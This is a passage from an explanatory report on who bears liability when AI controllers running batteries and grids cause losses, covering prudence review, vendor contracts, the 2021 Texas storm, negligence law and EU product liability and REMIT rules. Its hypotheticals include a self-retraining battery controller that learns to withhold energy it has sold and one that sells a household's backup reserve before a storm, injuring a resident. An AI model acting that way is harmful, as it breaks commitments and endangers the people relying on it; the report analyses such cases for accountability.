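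Delaware long used a more lenient test. According to Cozen O'Connor's *Delaware's Recent Shift to the Prudence Standard*, the state's commission generally had to accept any cost a utility incurred in good faith, unless there was evidence of fraud, waste or abuse of discretion. A utility that honestly believed its vendor's sales pitch would probably have recovered the $1 million under that test, but the prudence standard also requires it to show that believing the pitch was reasonable.

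When a human trader loses money, a commission can ask what the trader knew at the time. When an AI operator loses money, no manager made the decision at the time, so the commission has to examine earlier decisions about which system to buy, what limits to set and how closely to watch it.

For the purchase, much depends on the words "should have known". The learned controller in the Houston simulations did well on 2024 data but poorly in Winter Storm Uri. A utility that looked only at the 2024 result and then lost money in another freeze would have a weak argument that it was being judged in hindsight, because the storm was public knowledge and a reasonable buyer in Texas would have asked for a test on it.

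The same reasoning applies to limits. A cap on how much sold energy the controller may hold back is simple to write, so a utility without one would need a good explanation. If the utility had set a sensible cap and the controller lost money within it, the utility would have a strong case that the loss was bad luck and that customers should cover it.

Monitoring matters because inaction can also be imprudent. Beecher, Reiter and Watkiss (2024) argue that commissions can use prudence principles to penalise utilities for inaction on known weather risks. A commission could treat drift the same way if a utility saw its controller's results worsen for months and left it running.

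What management "knew" is harder to establish when the information reached only the controller. Suppose the controller's data feed showed the shortage coming, but no employee looked at the feed and the controller kept selling. The utility could say that management did not know, and its customers could reply that a company should know what its own systems have received. The customers have the better argument, because otherwise a utility could lower the standard it has to meet by automating. The Pennsylvania test was written with human managers in mind and does not settle this question.

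Hindsight is also harder to avoid with software. After a loss, an engineer can rerun the evening with a hundred different penalty weights and find several that would have made money, but this is weak evidence of which weight was reasonable beforehand. A fairer test would run the exact version of the model that was in use, with only data from before the loss. If nobody can explain why the model acted as it did, the utility can defend only how it chose and supervised the model. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence by Electric Utilities* (Slate, Parisot and colleagues, 2024) raises a related difficulty for software that advises people, where a reviewer has to work out what the operator would have done without the advice.

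Commissions also have few comparable cases. Power Magazine points out that prudence review depends on comparisons, which are difficult when a technology is new, suppliers are few and each system is custom-made. Reviewing the decision before the money is spent doesn't solve this, because the commission doesn't yet have the facts it needs to approve or cap the cost.

Rulings on AI are still rare, and those that Slate and colleagues discuss concern smaller matters than a failed dispatch decision. In a 2023 rate case, a claimant alleged that Philadelphia Gas Works had broken state rules by delegating customers' payment plans to an algorithm. Slate and colleagues expect commissions to argue more often over whether AI spending is a capital investment or an operating expense. Under traditional rate-making, shareholders earn a return on capital investments but not on operating expenses, so a utility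 may prefer to build its own system even when renting one would be cheaper for customers. Slate and colleagues consider it particularly questionable for a utility to build its own AI data centre, because it could buy cloud services instead.

Arizona may provide clearer guidance. On 24 March 2026, a member of the state's commission opened a docket, or formal inquiry, on AI in the daily running of plants and distribution systems (Arizona Corporation Commission, *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry*, 2026). EEPower's *Arizona's AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need to Prove* calls it the first state inquiry of its kind and lists recovering costs from customers among its main topics. The article predicts that utilities will have to show what their systems actually do and how they log it, as well as what the systems are supposed to do.

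Avoiding AI may eventually count as imprudent for a utility, too. Slate and colleagues suggest that regulators and courts could require utilities to use AI where the safety benefits are large enough. A utility that kept to a simple rule and lost money might then have to explain why it had not bought a better system.

### What the contract passes to the vendor

An owner or utility that has paid for a loss may try to recover it from the vendor. Their contracts with vendors are usually confidential, so the figures below are invented.

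A *liability cap* limits what the vendor can owe. Suppose the vendor charges €120,000 a year and its liability is capped at one year's fees. Three evenings like the one in the battery case would cost €122,400, which exceeds the cap. But the owner may recover nothing even for the first evening, because it would first have to show that the vendor broke the contract, for instance by failing to use reasonable skill. A loss on a sensible bet does not prove a breach. Many commercial contracts also exclude lost profits, and the vendor could argue that this exclusion covers trading losses.

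A *performance guarantee* avoids the argument about fault. Suppose a battery could have earned €5 million in a year with perfect knowledge of prices, and the vendor guarantees 80% of that, or €4 million. The owner can compare two numbers without having to understand the model. But because the guarantee covers the whole year, the vendor owes nothing if the battery loses €1 million in one evening and still earns €4.1 million for the year. A guarantee based on revenue alone also leaves out battery wear, the same omission that made one of the planners in the New York battery study lose money.

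*Revenue sharing* pays the vendor a percentage of what the battery earns. It should give both companies the same interest, but it can do the opposite if the vendor shares only the gains. Suppose the AI operator can follow one of two strategies in a given month:

- Strategy A earns a certain €100,000.
- Strategy B earns €130,000 with 95% probability and loses €1 million with 5% probability. Its expected value is 0.95 × €130,000 − 0.05 × €1,000,000 = €73,500.

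A is clearly better for the two companies together. But a vendor that receives 10% of gains and bears no losses expects €10,000 from A and 0.95 × €13,000 = €12,350 from B. It gains €2,350 by tuning the AI towards B, and the owner's expected income falls from €90,000 to €61,150. The vendor's preference changes with the terms:

| Vendor's terms | Expected from A, per month | Expected from B, per month | Vendor prefers |
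|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of each month's gain, no losses | €10,000 | €12,350 | B |
| 10% of gains and 10% of losses | €10,000 | €7,350 | A |
| 10% of both, but never more than €40,000 for a loss | €10,000 | €10,350 | B |
| 10% of the year's net gain, no payment for a net loss | €10,000 | about €8,250 | A |

A is more attractive to the vendor if it bears more than 4.7% of the losses, because 4.7% of a €1 million loss, at a probability of 5%, has an expected cost equal to the extra €2,350. For the same reason, a liability cap below €47,000 cancels the benefit of loss sharing. The loss-sharing clause and the cap may be pages apart in the contract, and different lawyers may have negotiated them.

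Annual settlement works because a bad month reduces the fee for the good ones. If the months are independent, B has a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of going a year without a loss. It would then earn €1.56 million, compared with €1.2 million for A. One bad month cuts B's total to €430,000, and two turn it into a loss. On average, the vendor would receive about €99,000 a year from B and €120,000 from A.

The 54% should also make owners cautious, because an owner with only one year of results would, more often than not, see B beat A by €360,000 and conclude that the vendor had done an excellent job. This can happen without any dishonesty, since a vendor that trains several controllers and keeps the one that has earned the most in fees will tend to choose B.

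Vendors would rightly object that a customer may leave after one large loss. That risk protects the owner if the relationship is worth enough to the vendor. If a €1 million loss would end the contract, the vendor prefers A as long as it expects more than €47,000 in future fees, which is less than five months' income from A. The protection is weaker near the end of a contract or when the vendor needs cash.

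Accountability is weakest when a regulated utility signs a contract that gives the AI vendor a share of gains but not losses, and the utility's commission lets it recover the losses from customers. Customers then pay for the failures of a strategy that the vendor chose and they had no say in. A commission could prevent this by including the contract in its prudence review and asking whether a reasonable utility would have agreed to those terms.

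### Texas, February 2021

A grid operator's decision can also cost a market participant money. The largest recent dispute of this kind comes from Texas, where people made the decision without AI. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates the grid and the wholesale market for most of the state, under the state's Public Utility Commission.

During Winter Storm Uri, almost half of Texas's generating equipment froze and went offline. ERCOT ordered blackouts, and the grid came within five minutes of total collapse, as the Supreme Court of Texas recounts in *Public Utility Commission of Texas v. Luminant Energy Company LLC* (2024). A formula on ERCOT's computers was supposed to raise the price of electricity as power ran short. On 15 February, while blackouts were under way, the price set by the formula fell as low as about $1,200/MWh. ERCOT was holding some capacity in reserve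 and believed the formula treated those reserves as a sign that the blackouts were over. A summary by the court's staff, *Pub. Util. Comm'n of Tex v. Luminant Energy Co*, says the algorithm did not account for deliberate blackouts.

The commission held an emergency meeting that evening and ordered ERCOT to make prices reflect the blackouts. ERCOT then manually entered a value that raised the price to $9,000/MWh, the legal maximum. This was also the commission's figure for the *value of lost load*, the price a customer would pay to avoid losing power. The commission's figure is the same kind of number as the penalty weight in a battery controller, but it applied to a whole market.

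ERCOT ended the last blackout order at 11.55 pm on 17 February but kept the price at $9,000 for about another 32 hours. Potomac Economics (2021), the market's independent monitor, concluded that this broke the commission's order and overpriced energy by $16 billion. That figure overstates what companies lost, because many of them generated their own power or had bought it in advance. Potomac Economics estimated that its proposed corrections would shift $5.1 billion between companies:

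- $3.2 billion for energy that companies bought or sold in real time.
- $1 billion in payments to generators for energy that nobody needed and they did not produce.
- $0.9 billion from a separate error, in which ERCOT priced reserves above $9,000.

Potomac Economics considered the two smaller amounts arguably more harmful because companies could hardly protect themselves against them. Even a buyer that had secured all the energy it needed in advance had to pay a share that could be ruinous.

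On 5 March, the commission refused to correct the energy prices. Its chairman, Arthur D'Andrea, argued that companies had made decisions based on those prices and that it was "nearly impossible to unscramble this sort of egg" (Watson, 2021, S&P Global). Contracts on a separate exchange depended on the same prices and were due to settle at 4 pm that day. A correction might have bankrupted a city utility or a cooperative that had traded in good faith. Six days later, Potomac Economics accepted that the delay had made the energy prices harder to correct, but it still asked the commission to fix at least the two smaller errors.

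Some companies then failed to pay what they owed, and ERCOT spread the shortfall among the others. CPS Energy, San Antonio's city-owned utility, said it was underpaid by at least $18 million as a result. So making each participant pay for its own position works only while that participant is solvent.

CPS sued ERCOT and lost in the Supreme Court of Texas (*CPS Energy v. Electric Reliability Council of Texas*, 2023). All nine justices agreed that CPS had to take its complaint to the commission first. The court also held, five to four, that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which usually protects a state from being sued without its consent. ERCOT is a private non-profit company, but the majority treated it as an arm of the state because the commission has complete authority over its budget and operations. The court therefore never decided whether the extra 32 hours at $9,000 were a mistake.

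The same ruling ended a claim over ERCOT's forecasts. Panda, a group of private investors, sought more than $2 billion. It said that it had built three power plants because ERCOT's reports predicted severe shortages, and that ERCOT forecast a surplus after construction had begun. A grid operator that used AI for such forecasts would have the same protection in Texas, no matter how poor the model was.

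The power company Luminant challenged the commission's orders instead. It said that buying electricity at $9,000 had cost it a net $1 billion. A lower court agreed that the commission had no power to set prices, but the Supreme Court of Texas reversed that decision in 2024. The Supreme Court considered whether the law allowed the orders but not whether they had been necessary, reasoning that the commission, unlike the courts, has the expertise to manage the industry.

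The court did not accept that the transactions could never be undone. ERCOT's rules allow it to recalculate the whole market's bills, and it had done so shortly before the storm. According to the law firm Reed Smith, after the ruling the authorities could resettle the prices but do not have to.

In Texas, a company that loses money because of the grid operator's decision has to ask the regulator for a correction, even when the regulator itself ordered the price. The consequences of the decision were political. All three commissioners resigned, the legislature created a financing scheme for companies with storm losses, and the maximum price is now $5,000/MWh.

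Neither ruling depended on a person having chosen the price. If an AI operator had set it, ERCOT would probably have had the same immunity, and the courts would have given the commission the same deference. A vendor that had supplied the AI could not rely on the same argument, because the state does not control its budget or operations. Other countries and states protect their grid operators differently, so the Texas rulings illustrate the obstacles a claimant may face but do not set a general rule.

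## Who must compensate people and businesses harmed by a decision?

The battery's owner owes the €48,000 imbalance charge even if nobody made a mistake. The factory that lost €500,000 of production cannot rely on a similar rule. It has to find a company that owed it a legal duty and usually show that the company's carelessness caused the loss. It cannot sue the AI itself, which is not a legal person. Erica Stanford, in a chapter of Kerrigan's *AI, Machine Learning & Big Data* (2025), argues that making AI a legal person would encourage companies to disclaim control over it. The factory is left with four possible defendants.

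| Defendant | Legal basis | What the factory must prove | Usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid operator | Connection contract or tariff, negligence | Often gross negligence | Limits on liability, sometimes immunity |
| Asset owner | Negligence | A duty to the factory, careless use of the controller, and that the factory would otherwise have kept its power | No contract with the factory, purely economic loss, other causes of the shortage |
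| Vendor | Negligence | Careless design, testing or updating | The same, and the vendor holds the evidence |
| Model developer | Negligence | A careless error in the model itself, not in how the vendor used it | The same, and an even more distant relationship |

Most legal systems define negligence by the same basic elements, though lawyers divide them differently. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care and failed to act as a reasonable company would have, and that failure must have caused a kind of loss that the law compensates. The factory's claim is weakest on this last requirement.

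### Lost production without physical damage

*Pure economic loss* is lost money that does not follow from injury or from damage to the claimant's own property. With some exceptions, many legal systems don't let claimants recover it by suing for negligence. In the best-known English case, *Spartan Steel & Alloys v Martin & Co* (1973), a contractor's workmen carelessly cut the power cable to a steelworks, which had no electricity for 14½ hours. The works had to remove the metal melting in its furnace, which reduced the metal's value by £368. It also lost £400 of profit on that melt and £1,767 on four more it could not start.

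The Court of Appeal awarded the £368 and the £400 but refused the £1,767. The contractor had caused all three losses by the same careless act, but only the first two followed from damage to the steelworks' property.

Suppose €60,000 of the factory's €500,000 loss comes from a batch that spoiled in the machines, including the lost profit on that batch, and the other €440,000 comes from production that never started. An English court would award at most €60,000, even if the factory could prove everything else.

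German law draws a similar line. Its Civil Code protects property and certain other rights against negligence, but not wealth as such. In 1964, the Federal Court of Justice allowed a poultry farmer to recover for eggs that spoiled in an incubator during a power cut. The owner of a factory that merely stands idle usually recovers nothing. France has no such general rule, and its courts ask whether the loss was a direct and certain result of the fault. The same decision could therefore cost the controller's owner far more in France than in Germany.

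Judges defend the rule mainly by pointing to the number of possible claims. One careless act can black out a whole city, and the total compensation could bankrupt any company. In *Spartan Steel*, Lord Denning added that power cuts are a hazard everyone faces, that most people make up the lost time, and that a business can insure itself or buy a standby generator.

This argument is convincing when a workman cuts a cable once, but less so when a controller decides every few minutes how much risk of a shortage to take. The factory can buy insurance, but it can't see or change the penalty weight, and the companies that can change it do not pay for the factory's loss.

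### The grid operator

The grid operator disconnected the factory deliberately, and probably rightly, because the alternative could have been a wider blackout. To get compensation, the factory would have to point to an earlier mistake, such as buying too little reserve or relying on a forecasting model that nobody had tested on cold evenings.

In the United States, a utility's *tariff* often blocks claims for compensation. A tariff is the list of prices and conditions that a utility files with its regulator, and it binds customers whether or not they have read it. Many tariffs exclude liability for interruptions caused by ordinary negligence. The usual justification is that customers would pay for the compensation through higher bills.

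New York's blackout of July 1977 produced the leading cases. Consolidated Edison's tariff protected it from claims for ordinary negligence but not for gross negligence, which New York's courts defined as failing to take even slight care. In *Food Pageant v. Consolidated Edison* (1981), a grocery chain persuaded a jury that the utility was grossly negligent, and the state's highest court upheld an award of $40,500 for spoiled food and lost business.

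Julius Strauss, a 77-year-old tenant, did worse after he was injured in a fall on the dark basement stairs of his apartment building during the same blackout. He had a contract with Consolidated Edison for his own apartment, but his landlord was the customer for the lighting on the stairs. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co.* (1985), the court held that the utility owed him no duty on the stairs. To keep liability manageable, it limited the duty to the utility's own customers, even though the utility's gross negligence was already established. Judge Meyer dissented, arguing that the utility should have had to show that such claims would be ruinous.

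If the factory were in New York and bought its electricity from the utility, it would have a contract with the utility, whereas Strauss had none covering the stairs. The factory would still need to prove gross negligence. A utility might be grossly negligent if it let an AI operator run without limits and ignored repeated warnings, but almost certainly not if it had tested the system and set a sensible cap.

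Germany limits these claims in section 18 of its Low Voltage Connection Ordinance. A network operator that was only ordinarily negligent does not have to compensate customers for purely financial losses from an interruption. For property damage caused by ordinary negligence, it owes each customer at most €5,000, and its total liability to all customers is also capped. A large factory is often connected at a higher voltage, so the terms of its connection agreement matter too.

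The German rule puts less of the burden of proof on customers. Where liability depends on fault and the loss is financial, the ordinance presumes that the network operator was grossly negligent unless it shows otherwise. This would matter a great deal if an AI system ran the network, because the New York factory would need to find out how the utility had chosen and supervised its software, while the German network operator would have to produce that evidence itself.

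### The asset owner

The factory has no contract with the battery's owner and may not even know which battery failed to deliver. It must first establish that the owner owed it a duty. After Winter Storm Uri, retail customers in Texas sued the companies whose power plants had stopped producing. In December 2023, a Texas court of appeals held that wholesale generators owed retail customers no duty to keep supplying the grid. An asset owner in Texas could use the same argument. The factory could reply that a frozen power plant cannot produce, whereas the controller withheld energy that it had already sold, but the ruling concerned the relationship between generators and customers more than the reason for the failure.

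Causation is a separate problem. Lawyers usually ask whether the loss would have happened *but for* the defendant's act. The missing 80 MWh amounts to 80 MW over one hour. Suppose the system was short by 200 MW and the grid operator disconnected customers in a fixed order to make up the shortfall. With the battery's 80 MW, it would have needed to disconnect only 120 MW, so a factory would have kept its power only if it was among the last 80 MW on the list. The case could therefore depend on the factory's place on that list, which neither the factory nor the owner has.

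The test gives odd results when several controllers make the same choice. Suppose two batteries each withhold 80 MW, and either failure alone would have cut the factory's power. Each owner can truthfully say that the factory would have lost power even if its own battery had delivered. Courts in many countries have special rules that can treat both acts as causes, but the factory must first discover that two batteries were involved. If both ran the same vendor's software, the vendor may be the more natural defendant.

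### The vendor and the model developer

Courts don't generally require a defendant to have foreseen the exact sequence of events, so a vendor may be liable even if nobody could have foreseen what its controller would learn. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), post office workers in Edinburgh left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because a burn from a lamp was foreseeable, even though the explosion was unexpected.

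In Kerrigan's book, Stanford applies the same reasoning to AI. She argues that unexpected behaviour is a predictable category of risk in machine learning, even if nobody can predict its form. A company should therefore expect to need monitoring, fail-safes and a way to return to a safe mode. She takes a similar view of *data poisoning*, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. Courts are likely to ask whether people in the industry knew that such attacks were possible.

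For an adaptive controller, this shifts the question of whether the vendor was careful from the original design to the period after delivery. Suppose the battery's controller retrains itself every night and, after three mild months, has learned that withholding sold energy usually pays, because its recent data included no shortages. The vendor couldn't have known which evening this would go wrong, but it could have tested each new version on a past shortage before letting it trade. If it didn't, and the test would have revealed the problem, the factory has a good argument that the vendor was careless. Breaking a legal duty, such as one in the EU AI Act, can also be evidence of fault.

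If the vendor ran the test and the controller passed, the claim will probably fail because nobody was careless. Even a careless vendor may owe the factory very little in England or Germany, where the bar on recovering pure economic loss applies even when the loss was foreseeable.

The developer of the underlying model is even harder to hold liable. It may have sold a general forecasting model without knowing that anyone would use it to trade power from a battery. It can also blame the vendor's penalty weight. Stanford notes that AI systems are often built from layers of algorithms, open-source libraries and outside data, which can leave victims unsure whom to sue. The factory would need both companies' records to show whose error caused its loss.

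### The EU's new product liability rules

Under product liability law, a manufacturer must compensate people for harm from a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends this principle to software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

To see how the rules work, suppose a vendor promises to keep enough energy in a household's battery for a power cut. The vendor's AI operator, which trades energy from the battery, sells that reserve just before a storm. The power fails, a medical device in the home stops, and a resident is seriously injured.

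The resident has to prove that the product was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The vendor can't avoid liability just by pointing to a warning in the manual. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, a court must also consider its failure to do so, which should help someone who relied on a battery for backup.

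The European Union's directive largely rules out a vendor's defence that the controller was safe on delivery and later learned to sell too much. A court deciding whether the product was defective must consider its ability to keep learning. According to the directive's recitals (the explanatory notes at its start), a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm it causes.

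The other way concerns control. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. A software manufacturer cannot use this defence while the software remains within its control, which lasts as long as it can supply updates. It can be liable for a harmful update or for failing to supply one that was necessary for safety. However, releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

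The *development-risk defence* is still available in most countries. It protects a manufacturer that can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product after the sale, knowledge gained during that period counts too. The defence looks weak for a controller that sells its reserve before a storm, because the Houston simulations in an earlier section exposed this kind of flaw with an ordinary test on old data.

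The directive also deals with the resident's lack of evidence. If the claim is plausible, the court must order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, within what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. It can require the vendor to present this evidence in an understandable form, which is important if the evidence consists of millions of lines of logs. Several presumptions then help the claimant:

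- The court presumes a defect if the vendor fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if there was an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.
- It presumes that a proven defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the resident needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

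The vendor may rebut each of these, so a vendor with good records is in a much better position than one that cannot reconstruct what its model did.

Several companies can be liable for the same damage. If the vendor built another company's defective model into its product, both companies are liable. The resident can claim the full amount from either, and the two companies must then settle how to divide it. A company that sells another firm's software under its own brand counts as a manufacturer, and so does one that develops a product for its own use. An asset owner can also become a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the controller outside the vendor's control and puts it back into service. Retraining a model with a new objective could count as a substantial modification if it creates a new risk that the vendor did not foresee in its original assessment.

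### What the factory cannot claim

None of this helps the factory if a company owns it, because only natural persons can claim for their losses under the directive. It also excludes property that people use exclusively for professional purposes, so the owner of a small bakery may be unable to claim for a ruined oven even if the bakery is not a company. The following losses could all come from one failure:

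| Loss | Covered if the product was defective? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Injury to a resident, including lost income | Yes | Personal injury |
| €200 of food spoiled in a family's freezer | Probably | Damage to private property |
| A designer's computer, used for work and at home | Yes | Property in mixed use |
| A baker's oven, used only for the business | No | Exclusively professional property |
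| A day's income lost by an uninjured freelancer | No | Pure economic loss |
| The factory's €500,000 | No | The claimant is a company |

The family could therefore have a claim for €200, while the factory has none for €500,000. The directive is meant to protect people's health and property, and companies are expected to protect themselves through contracts and insurance. This expectation makes sense for a vendor and an owner who have negotiated with each other, but the factory had no chance to negotiate with either.

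The word "defective" sets another limit because it refers to a product's safety, not how well it works. A controller that only loses money for its owner is therefore not defective in this sense. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for companies that sell AI agents under their own brand, which will be liable for harm to people but not for lost money. It contrasts them with the bank JPMorgan, which makes customers bear the losses its AI agent causes.

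Electricity is a product under the directive, as it was under the old one from 1985. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held a network operator liable as a manufacturer after excess voltage damaged a household's appliances. If an AI system running the grid let the voltage rise too far, the grid operator could face the same kind of claim. It would be hard to bring such a claim over a power cut, because no electricity was delivered that could be defective.

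### When the rules start to apply

The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, and the EU corrected it in May. Controllers already on the market by then stay under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product. It is also unclear how much an old controller must change through retraining to count as a new one, and the first disputes over AI operators may well be about that question.

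Each member state must put the directive into national law by 9 December, and many are late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while Spain, Portugal, Greece, Luxembourg and Malta had made no publicly known progress. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the Bundestag has since passed Germany's law, in October, and that it applies from 9 December. Austria had only a ministerial draft in November, and Bulgaria's bill had not reached parliament by 27 November, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026).

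These delays matter because a directive doesn't by itself allow one private party to sue another. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person would have to rely on existing national law, which courts should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. Bulgaria's draft would apply retroactively to close the gap.

Even if countries adopt them on time, the national laws will differ somewhat. Finland does not allow the development-risk defence, while Germany keeps it for most products. Reed Smith also notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals seem to make it easier for claimants to benefit from the presumptions about complex products, which may conflict with the directive.

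### The AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped the factory more directly. It would have covered fault-based claims by companies as well as individuals. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output or its failure to produce one. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

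It would have made the factory's case easier to prove, but the factory might still not have recovered its loss. National law would still have decided which kinds of damage count, so rules like Germany's and England's against compensating pure economic loss would have stayed in place. The factory mainly missed out on access to evidence, which would have helped most in countries like France.

The European Parliament is now divided over whether to revive the idea of an AI liability law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in October in which Socialists and Greens called for a new law, while the centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already gave the EU a full set of rules. However, the AI Act does not settle who must pay compensation. It imposes duties before harm occurs and contains no rules on liability afterwards,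 as the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* explains.

The Florence School of Regulation gives the example of an AI system that is meant to improve the grid but malfunctions and damages it. The Product Liability Directive does not apply, because the network company is not a natural person and uses its transformers only for business. The company must rely on national law, which the EU has not harmonised. Unlike the factory, it has suffered damage to property, such as a burnt transformer, so the rule against pure economic loss does not apply to that damage. But the burden of proof and any limits on the claim will depend on the country, even if the same vendor supplied the same faulty update on both sides of a border.

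### North America, August 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power in a blackout that involved a software failure but no AI. The official investigation, by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004), found that the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working shortly after 2.14 pm. The operators did not know this and took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well.

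Between 3.05 and 3.41 pm, three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines failed after sagging into trees the company had allowed to grow too tall. The regional coordinator, the Midwest ISO, could not help in time, partly because one of its analysis tools had been out of action for much of the afternoon. A staff member had turned off the tool's automatic mode to fix a problem and forgotten to turn it back on. The task force concluded that FirstEnergy could have stopped the blackout from spreading by disconnecting about 1,500 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron before another major line failed at 4.05 pm.

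General Electric, which had supplied the alarm software, later traced the failure to a programming error that occurred only under a rare combination of timings. The task force nevertheless put most of the blame on FirstEnergy. It criticised the company for poor tree trimming, for not understanding the weaknesses of its own system, and for having no reliable way to tell operators when their tools had failed. A user of AI could expect similar treatment. Even if a vendor's error causes the initial failure, investigators will ask why the user didn't notice it.

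The task force estimated that the 2003 blackout cost the United States $4–10 billion. Ohio courts dismissed three proposed class actions by customers because complaints about utility service belonged before the state commission. FirstEnergy agreed in 2004 to pay its shareholders $89.9 million to settle lawsuits that also concerned its accounts and a damaged nuclear plant. The company paid no federal fine for breaking reliability standards because the standards were voluntary at the time. Congress made them enforceable in 2005, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

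### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

At 12.33 pm on 28 April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The Spanish government's report of June 2025 and the factual report published that October by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, both describe a rise in voltage that led generators to disconnect, which pushed the voltage up further. Much of this happened automatically and within seconds, but automatic protection that follows fixed settings is not AI. Neither report names an AI system as a cause. They therefore do not support the account by Xiao and colleagues, who present the blackout as a failure of AI and write that AI systems for forecasting and stability "failed to provide early warning".

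The government's report blamed several parties. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, had scheduled ten conventional power plants that could help control the voltage, the lowest number that year. One plant had dropped out the evening before, and Red Eléctrica did not replace it. Several of the running plants did not reduce the voltage as much as the rules required, and some generators disconnected before the voltage reached the level at which they were allowed to. Red Eléctrica blamed the power companies for failing to control the voltage, and the power companies blamed Red Eléctrica for scheduling too few plants.

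The day after the blackout, a judge at Spain's National Court opened an inquiry into possible computer sabotage, but the government's investigators found no evidence of a cyberattack. The oil company Repsol put its losses at about €175 million and said it would seek to recover them. Like the factory, Repsol is a company, so European product liability law would not help it, and much of its loss may be production that never took place. It also has to show whose fault caused the loss, and the government's report names failures by both the grid operator and the generators.

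## Who answers when the AI's bids break market rules?

To recover its money, Repsol has to prove a loss and show who caused it. A market regulator can punish a company for a bid even if no victim comes forward, and in the EU it usually doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to break the rules. So an owner whose AI operator distorts a price is at greater risk of a fine than of a claim for compensation.

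### The EU's rules for trading algorithms

The EU's 2011 Regulation on Wholesale Energy Market Integrity and Transparency (REMIT) bans insider trading and market manipulation in wholesale electricity and gas markets. National regulators investigate breaches and impose fines. The EU's Agency for the Cooperation of Energy Regulators (ACER) monitors trading data and alerts them to suspicious orders. Since 2024, ACER has also been able to investigate some cross-border cases, but it can't fine anyone for manipulation.

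The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1106* (2024) revised REMIT and added rules for algorithms. It defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines order parameters such as timing, price or quantity "with limited human intervention or no such intervention at all". Software that only forwards or confirms orders does not count.

REMIT's definition of algorithmic trading doesn't mention AI, so it can cover a fixed rule that charges a battery when the price is below €20/MWh as well as a learned controller. It can also cover systems that traders supervise. Fluence stressed to the Australian regulator that people oversee its bidding software, but under REMIT a program that sets the price of each bid within a trader's limits would probably still count as algorithmic trading. The EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, interprets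 the similar definition in financial law this way, according to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*.

In its non-binding guidance to national regulators, ACER (2024) excludes programs that only suggest a trade for a person to check and place.

Article 5a of the revised law sets out what a company must do if it trades with algorithms:

- It must tell its national regulator and ACER that it does so.
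- Its systems must have enough capacity, suitable trading limits, and controls that prevent erroneous orders or a disorderly market.
- Other controls must ensure that the systems comply with REMIT and the rules of the exchange.
- It must test its systems fully, monitor them properly, and have a plan for when they fail.
- If the regulator asks, it must describe its trading strategies, limits, controls and tests. It must keep records of these matters for five years.

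All these duties fall on the market participant, the company that places the orders. The company is not exempt when its algorithm acts on its own, since a lack of human intervention is part of what triggers the duties. It must still notify if it bought the algorithm from someone else, because ACER counts vendors' products, however simple or complex.

A vendor that only supplies software has no duties under Article 5a, so the owner of a finished product must answer for tests that the vendor may have run without sharing the results. An owner would be wise to secure access to those results in the contract.

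The "fully tested" requirement is also hard to apply to an adaptive controller, because the regulation does not specify whether each retrained version needs a new test. If one test before launch were enough, the requirement would mean little for a controller that retrains itself every night, given how much the Houston controllers differed after training on the same data.

### Few companies have declared their algorithms

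On EPEX, one of Europe's largest power exchanges, automated systems accounted for 44% of traded volume in 2020 and 70% in 2024, according to figures cited in ACER's *REMIT Quarterly* for the first quarter of 2026. Yet only 671 of the 21,169 companies and people on the European register of market participants (3.2%) had declared that they trade algorithmically, almost two years after the duty to declare this took effect in May 2024.

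The two figures are less contradictory than they look, partly because many registered participants rarely trade. Only 2,812 were active on organised marketplaces in the first quarter of 2026. If all 671 participants that had declared an algorithm were among them, they made up about 24% of active participants. A few large traders could also account for most of the automated volume. ACER still considers the number of declarations too low given what its analysts see in the market.

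The penalties may be part of the reason. The revised law requires every country to set its maximum fine for market manipulation at 15% of a company's annual turnover or higher. It sets similar minimums for several other breaches, but not for breaches of Article 5a, so each country decides how much a company risks by failing to declare or test its algorithm.

From 29 October 2027, the trading data that ACER receives will include an identification code for the algorithm behind a transaction. A regulator could then pick out every order from one controller without first asking the company. If the controller keeps learning, the code will be less useful unless it also shows which version was running.

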